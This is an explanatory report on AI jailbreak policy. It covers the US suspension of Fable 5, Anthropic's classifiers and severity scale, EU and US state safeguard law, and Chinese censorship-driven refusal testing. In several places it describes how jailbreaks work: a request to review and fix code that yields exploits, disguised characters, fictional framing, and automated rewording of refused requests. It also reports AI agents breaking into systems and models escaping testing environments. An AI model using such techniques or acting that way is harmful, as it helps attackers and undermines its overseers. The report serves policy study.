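The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable's safeguards against malicious use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the administration's letter gave no details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but this does not explain what had been wrong with the model.

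Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic gave weaker models the same task, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. These results would largely answer the government's concern about this technique, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in ending the controls.

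Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June it described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known flaws, and did not mention any attack code. It disclosed the code on 30 June, but still described the work as routine cyber defence. Defenders do write such code to prove that a flaw is real, but Anthropic's own list of uses counts writing exploits as a high-risk task that Fable 5 should refuse. The safeguards therefore seem to have allowed something they were meant to stop, even if a weaker model could have written the code too.

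The outside commentators who took a position mostly sided with Anthropic. Willison (2026), the programmer who had written about ChatGPT jailbreaks in 2022, called the news "nuts". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, largely accepts that weaker models could do the same work. It appears to cite Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has discussed reviewing parts of Amazon's report, as agreeing. But it also treats the government's worry as straightforward, since a jailbroken model with strong hacking abilities could threaten national security. It notes that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have beaten Fable 5 by other means, including disguised characters and fictional stories.

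Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was minor and that nobody had found a universal one. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lends some independent support, since its testers found no universal jailbreak in July either, but by then the model had the new classifier.

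Amazon's technique probably gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But somebody had bypassed the model's safeguards within three days of its release, and officials could reasonably worry that the next technique might give attackers more.

Anthropic took the directive to mean that one narrow jailbreak was reason enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company warned that this standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It is unclear whether officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, but in the end they did not insist on them, since they lifted the controls once Anthropic could block one technique nearly all the time.

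### The safety margin and the new classifier

The argument over whether the jailbreak mattered depends on how Anthropic decides what to block. Much cybersecurity work is dual-use. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a guide that sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
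| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates | Allow, apart from some false alarms |

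Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking the safety margin. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that each request is harmful and blocks anything above 50%. An attacker who disguises a harmful request so that it scores 40% gets through. If the company blocks everything above 5%, the attacker needs a far better disguise, but an honest programmer whose request scores 10% is refused. Redwood Research made the same kind of choice with its injury filter in 2022.

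The margin also limits the damage from a successful jailbreak, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier exposes requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as a minor jailbreak of this kind. It distinguishes these from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. The distinction is useful, but Anthropic decides where the margin ends and therefore which failures count as minor.

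Anthropic responded to the directive with a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Fable 5's margin was already much wider than that of earlier Claude models at launch, so it was not part of this response. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few remaining answers may lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, users get a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles it.

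Nobody outside Anthropic has clearly confirmed the 99% figure. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, verified it, but Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The figure also covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one.

If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, its repair added little security. Opus 4.8 was one of the weaker models that could find the same flaws, so a blocked user may get the answer from it instead. The repair added much more if Fable 5 would have gone on to find flaws that Opus 4.8 could not, as the government presumably feared.

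Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. Users had already complained about over-refusal in the launch version. The Resilient Cyber article describes one case, in which a classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8 while the writer was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks.

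### The June order and access before release

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It sought voluntary government review of new models and created a clearinghouse for federal agencies to handle information about software flaws. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies, as officials developed the approach.

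Voluntary review gives officials no power to stop a release, which may be why they turned to export controls when they became worried about Fable 5. The US government was among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch by attacking them, but this did not prevent the dispute.

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely:

- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security before broad release, along with their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work beside them during the tests.
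- **Information.** Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and share its reports on attackers before publication. It will also take part in the new clearinghouse.
- **Research.** It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and give the government computing power for testing and research.
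- **Standards.** It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The early access could prevent a repeat if officials find a worrying jailbreak before hundreds of millions of people depend on the model. But Anthropic did not say how long testers would have or what would happen if they objected, and it did not offer the government a veto. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June directive met none of these conditions.

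The timing strongly suggests that government pressure produced at least some of these promises. Anthropic made them on the day it got its best public model back, after being unable to sell it for more than two weeks. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will. The pressure explains less of what Anthropic promised, because the company says the promises combine new proposals with work it was already doing. It had collaborated with the government on testing for nearly two years.

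The company also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night. Such channels matter because a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has first-hand knowledge of the problem and also a stake in it.

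### Why nobody promises perfect resistance

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. The company benefits if people believe this, since it makes each failure easier to excuse. But AISI has beaten every system it attacked, which supports the claim.

One reason is that a classifier learns from a limited number of examples, while people can word a request in endless ways. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a mathematical version of this argument in June 2026. His proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a computer could check leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev concluded that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

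Such a proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find or how much harm the answer could do. It applies equally to a safeguard that fails in ten minutes and one that would take a skilled attacker ten years to beat. The proof is therefore a good reason not to demand perfect safeguards, but it doesn't justify accepting weak ones.

The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 shows why it is hard to block attackers without also blocking programmers. Programmers ask models to find and fix flaws in their code every day. An attacker with a copy of somebody else's code can make the same request, then exploit the flaws instead of fixing them. A classifier can't reliably tell the two apart. If the company blocked both, it would lose the programmers as users and leave more flaws for attackers to find.

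Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop, so that only narrow ones would be easy, and to use monitoring to catch people who developed a universal one anyway. To make that monitoring possible, it requires customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, and it admits that this policy does real harm to its relations with customers.

Anthropic argued that, with these measures, Fable 5 posed about the same risk as models already on sale. Officials could accept that no safeguard is perfect and still disagree, because a more capable model does more damage when its safeguards fail. To settle such a disagreement, both sides need a way to measure how bad a particular jailbreak is, and in June 2026 the industry had not agreed on one.

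### Anthropic's severity scale

Within days of Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches or greatly speeds up the work of an expert, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
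- **Breadth** is how many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill somebody needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that anybody can find online gets the full score, while one that takes specialists months to develop scores 0.

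Adding the four scores gives the initial level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the multiple were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, perhaps because a fix will take a long time, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is automatically CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

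Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that huge numbers of computer systems use to log their activity. In its hypothetical, a jailbroken model could have found the flaw in December 2021, before anyone had disclosed it and when no other tool or model could find it. The attacker's capability gain would be high, and the jailbreak would be more serious still if the technique were easy to find and use.

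Now suppose a model finds the same flaw today after the same jailbreak. Log4Shell is famous and every security scanner can detect it, so the model gives an attacker nothing new, whereas in 2021 it would have. Capability gain is therefore 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the technique is posted on a public forum and works on the first attempt.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a simple database attack from a common tutorial is rated CJS-0.

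It makes sense to measure what a jailbreak adds beyond what other models already offer, but a jailbreak's score can then fall to zero without any repair because other models have caught up. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests that this could take only months. If three competing models all give the same dangerous help, each developer can also point to the other two and claim that its own jailbreak adds nothing.

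The scale also incorporates the argument Anthropic had just used against the government. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique would score 0 for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. An official who doubted Anthropic's tests would have the same reason to doubt that score, so the scale would be more useful in such a dispute if an independent party measured the capability gain.

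### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks. The table compares it with Anthropic's draft, using the descriptions in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* and Kumari's *Explained*.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
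|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Result | Four scores added to give a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Four scores from 0 to 3, combined into a rating from low to critical |
| Role of capability gain | A score of 0 ends the assessment | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
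| Status | Early draft, open to feedback | Version 1.0, open to comments until 21 December 2026 |

The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and the two measures of ease under likelihood. Its top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can carry out attacks about as well as one with no safeguards. The top score for scope requires a technique to work, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. This is a fairly low standard for breadth compared with FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak.

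The Forum's baseline also changes. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy such attacks as a service, so a jailbreak that only helps with one would score 0 for capability gain. The Forum stresses that a score of 0 does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that companies should handle such cases through their ordinary policies.

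The two scales are so similar that they probably share an origin. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. But Anthropic had announced in June that it was drafting a common framework with companies including Google and Microsoft, both founding members of the Forum.

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and offers some warning about how people might use such ratings. Resilient Cyber, responding to Anthropic's proposal, argues that CVSS became a useful common language but a poor guide to what to fix first. The score does not record whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that gives more weight to circumstances.

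Jailbreak ratings could mislead in the same way. The same technique might be a nuisance against a shop's customer service chatbot but disastrous against a model that controls a company's servers. A single rating would not distinguish the two cases, so each organisation would have to add its own assessment, and Resilient Cyber expects that most will not.

The article also objects to letting AI companies own the scale that grades their products' failures. The Forum is broader than any one company, but its members still have that conflict of interest. The article argues that an organization such as OWASP would be a better owner. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks and is developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The article's writer is a founding member of the scoring project, which also includes people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.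 The Forum advises against relying on its own ratings until it has revised them.

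## What does European and American state law require of safeguards?

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced AI models to attack their own models, document the results and reduce the risks they find. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or to undergo audits. These laws generally do not specify how well a safeguard must resist jailbreaks. They have visibly changed what companies document and report, but there is little evidence so far that they have made any model harder to jailbreak.

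### Which models does the AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks. A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most powerful models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models.

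Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

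Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety guidance assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or also consider what a model can do.

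The European Union's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This goes further than Biden's order, which did not require companies to run such tests. But Article 55 does not specify what result counts as passing or how hard the testers must try.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill in such details. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

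The chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the company releases the model. Fine-tuning here means training a model further to remove its refusals. A company that lets anyone download its model therefore has to consider attacks that a company with a closed model can largely prevent.

Companies also have to test whether their safeguards work, and the more a release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company considers it safe to release only because a classifier blocks dangerous answers. The company would have to attack that classifier intensively, with at least the skill it expects of real attackers. It would also have to consider whether people have already found ways around the classifier, and how likely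 the classifier is to become less effective.

Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error that allows for somebody getting past the safeguards. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk. Anthropic dropped a similar promise to pause from its own policy in February 2026, but as a signatory it is still committed to the Code's version. However, each company defines acceptable risk for itself, and the Code does not define "sufficiently robust", so companies have a lot of freedom to be lenient.

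Outside evaluators are a partial check on that freedom. Before releasing a model, a company must normally also have it tested by qualified evaluators who do not depend on the company financially. The evaluators need enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases) and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside testing only if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty.

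After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections partly address Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that jailbreaks are hard to report safely. But signatories set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may not benefit.

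### When must a company report an incident?

The Code sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
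| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and explain how any safeguards failed or how someone got around them. These reports could give the AI Office a record of which jailbreaks cause harm. Companies' own misuse reports provide this information only selectively.

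A jailbreak that has not caused harm does not trigger these deadlines. Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which led to no reported harm, would probably not have counted as a serious incident. But if a jailbreak seriously undermines a company's argument that its model is safe, the company must update the safety report it gave the AI Office.

### Who signed, and why?

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

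A company that signs the Code can follow it to show that it obeys the Act, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, and under *Article 55* it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta therefore has the same basic duties as Google if it sells an equally advanced model in Europe, but has to make its own case that it has met them.

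### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

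The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some requests concerned copyright and training data, and others concerned safety. Nemko Digital, a certification business, lists the safety subjects as model theft, access for outside evaluators, companies' responses to those evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release.

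That list has no separate item for jailbreak resistance, though outside evaluators often test it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, adds that companies whose models pose systemic risk got further questions about Article 55. Those questions may cover adversarial testing.

The Commission became more forceful as reports spread of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações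 da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the companies had been reporting incidents. But she said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a reporting deadline is of limited use, because it starts only when the company learns of an incident.

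These incidents mostly concern misalignment, and it is unclear whether the Act applies to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about its scope. The Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, according to a passage quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Whether the Act applies would be much easier to settle for a jailbreak of a chatbot already on sale in Europe.

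On 9 November, Virkkunen was still describing formal investigations as a possible next step, and the Commission had not announced any decision or fine against a developer under these rules. The Commission's strongest power for checking safeguards may be its right to test a model itself. A European Union regulation that took effect on 10 August lets it demand access to a model's source code and weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the testers' activity, which would make it harder for the company to prepare for the particular attacks they use.

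### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much less demanding about safeguards. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

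SB 53's wording leaves much to the developer. A passage METR quotes requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" matters such as adopting recognised standards and the industry's best practices. A company could describe a weak approach accurately, follow it and comply with this part of the law. A company that promised strong safeguards and then failed to provide them would be at greater legal risk.

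New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on developers' own frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. Auditors can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but if they check only whether the company followed its framework, they can approve a company whose safeguards are easy to break.

The difference between Europe and California matters most when a company's framework is poor. The European Commission can reject the company's judgement, test the model and demand stronger safeguards, while California can mainly punish the company for breaking its commitments or failing to make required disclosures.

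### Has the law changed what companies do?

The law has probably changed AI companies' safety documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, also found that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

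By July 2026, Google DeepMind had added manipulation to its framework, a change that closely matches the Code's requirement that signatories assess harmful manipulation. European influence is therefore plausible, but Google may have had its own reasons.

The case that the law strengthened jailbreak defences is weaker. Before the Code appeared, Anthropic had deployed stricter biological safeguards and OpenAI had described its own. Both companies knew the AI Act was coming and may have been preparing for it, but they cite their own frameworks when explaining this work.

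Much of the law also codified what leading companies already did, such as publishing frameworks and hiring outside testers. METR's example framework shows this overlap. METR first based it on the European Code and its own survey of companies' existing policies, then added California's requirements. A single document could therefore cover most of what a developer needs in both places. CSET suggested in 2025 that the Code might shape expectations outside Europe, and the example framework is a small sign that it has.

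Law could have had more effect on companies that were doing less, but the evidence is mixed. Mistral signed the Code, yet it came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the institute urged it to publish a full safety framework. xAI signed the safety chapter and fell from fourth to seventh, while Meta did not sign and rose from sixth to fourth. The index covers many subjects besides safeguards, and a company may have given the AI Office documents it has not published. More importantly, the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone.

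### Does the law just reward paperwork?

Critics can reasonably object that a company can meet most of these requirements by hiring people to write reports rather than to improve classifiers. METR, for instance, wrote an example framework to meet or exceed the European and Californian requirements, though it warned that the framework might not fully comply. METR does not believe that following the framework would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

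Rules that let a state fine a company for breaking its own framework can also give the company a reason to promise less. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's stated reason was competition, and there is no direct evidence that SB 53 influenced its decision.

Nobody yet knows how to write a good numerical standard for jailbreak resistance. If a law required a safeguard to withstand an expert for 40 hours, for example, a company could choose a weak expert. A requirement to document tests can stay in force as the tests improve. It also lets regulators compare a company's results with those of outside testers, and it creates legal risk for false claims that might previously have caused only embarrassment.

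This is a good argument for starting with documentation, but it works only if someone checks the documents against the models. Europe has given the Commission that power, but the Commission's main problem may be a shortage of staff. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to pay technical specialists much more and recruit them faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done even though it had no law to enforce.

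## How do Chinese content rules shape what chatbots refuse?

Before a Chinese company can launch a chatbot that might influence public opinion, it has to assess the model's safety and file with the government. The standard test covers 31 risks, most of them political or social, so companies have a reason to filter that content and train their models to refuse it. Chinese models refuse many more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. But several leading Chinese models have done little to stop people from getting help with weapons or hacking.

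### What the Interim Measures require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of ideals such as patriotism and harmony. They also forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

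A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment before release, and its provider must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites official figures showing that 238 services completed this process in 2024. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports a total of 611 by November 2025.

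### The 31 risks and the three tests

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) explains how to test a chatbot, which the Measures do not. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued it and told companies to submit the test results when they file. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept TC260's 31 risks and main pass marks.

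A company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The standard sets a minimum for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 8 × 50 = 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 9 × 50 = 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 5 × 20 = 100 |
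| Other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 7 × 20 = 140 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical information | 2 × 20 = 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them in the first two groups. The company decides how to distribute the other 870 or more.

The model then takes three tests:

1. **Safe content.** The company draws at least 1,000 questions from this bank. At least 90% of the replies must contain none of the 31 risks, so up to 100 in 1,000 may fail.
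2. **Questions to refuse.** A second bank has at least 500 questions covering the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 for each. The company draws at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. **Questions to answer.** A third bank, also of at least 500, covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, as well as gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the 300 or more questions drawn.

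For a sample of 300, the second test requires at least 285 refusals (300 × 0.95), so the model may answer up to 15 questions it should have refused. The standard does not require these failures to be spread across different risks. If a bank of 500 has the minimum of 20 questions on separatism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12 and still pass if it answered no more than three of the others. A pass is therefore weak evidence of worst-case reliability.

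The third test works like the safe questions in XSTest, because a model that refuses everything about China will fail it. But the first test still applies to the model's answers, so a company does best if its chatbot answers a question about Chinese history in an officially acceptable way. TC260's 2024 document tells companies to check users' input to guide the model towards "positive" content.

The company may run all these tests itself. Under the 2024 document, the managers responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance must sign the report. A company that misses a requirement can explain why and describe its plan to meet it, so a missed pass mark does not automatically end the application. The 2025 standard is officially only recommended, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because officials use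 it when they review filings. CSET, which translated the standard, questions how well China can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

### Filters, classifiers and training

The standard also requires companies to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including 200 for each risk to socialist values, and to update it at least weekly. Frequent updates suit political censorship because a protest or scandal can make a harmless name sensitive overnight. Companies also use classifiers that cover all 31 risks to filter training data and check replies. They may not train on any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard suggests further training on examples that people have labelled for safety to make risky replies less likely.

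The 2024 document also told companies to restrict users through measures such as suspending service after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 version lets each company set the limits but requires it to tell users the rule.

The government's influence on this work is easier to trace than the influence of most Western policies, because officials specified the tools and then checked for them. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. Afterwards, according to Pan and Xu, the CAC said that 360 and DeepInsight Technology had improved their models' accuracy in blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC had an interest in claiming success, but the work closely matches what it had demanded.

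Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu helped draft the 2024 document, and DeepSeek joined for the 2025 standard. Some requirements may therefore describe what these companies were already doing.

### How often do Chinese models refuse political questions?

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many on subjects that Chinese censors are known to suppress, and repeated each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

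The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different customers cannot fully explain it. The tested version of ChatGLM also predated the Measures, so its low refusal rate fits the theory that regulation increased refusals. But Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and they do not claim to prove that regulation was the cause.

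Chinese content rules affect what chatbots say as well as what they refuse. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. State media may also affect models through their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English.

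Chinese models refuse more only on some topics. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China. Across the wide range of social issues studied, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this sensitivity by changing only the place named in a request. In one example, Kimi helped to organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities. Four Chinese models refused 86% of political requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China, but they refused only 23% of those requests.

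The experiment also distinguished requests to express political opinions from requests to organise people. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government, but 54% of requests to mobilise people in *support* of one. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. When asked to classify the requests, the models could usually distinguish criticism from mobilisation, so they probably did not refuse criticism alone because they misunderstood it.

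Counting refusals in English can miss some of this. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models evaded 23% of the political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. For example, they directed users to official channels.

### How well do the models resist jailbreaks?

Liu and colleagues then used a program to reword requests that the models had refused, and the Chinese models complied with 74.5% of those they had first refused in English. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that even political refusals, which get the most testing under the standard, are easy to get around. Across all the models, those that refused most often were no harder to jailbreak.

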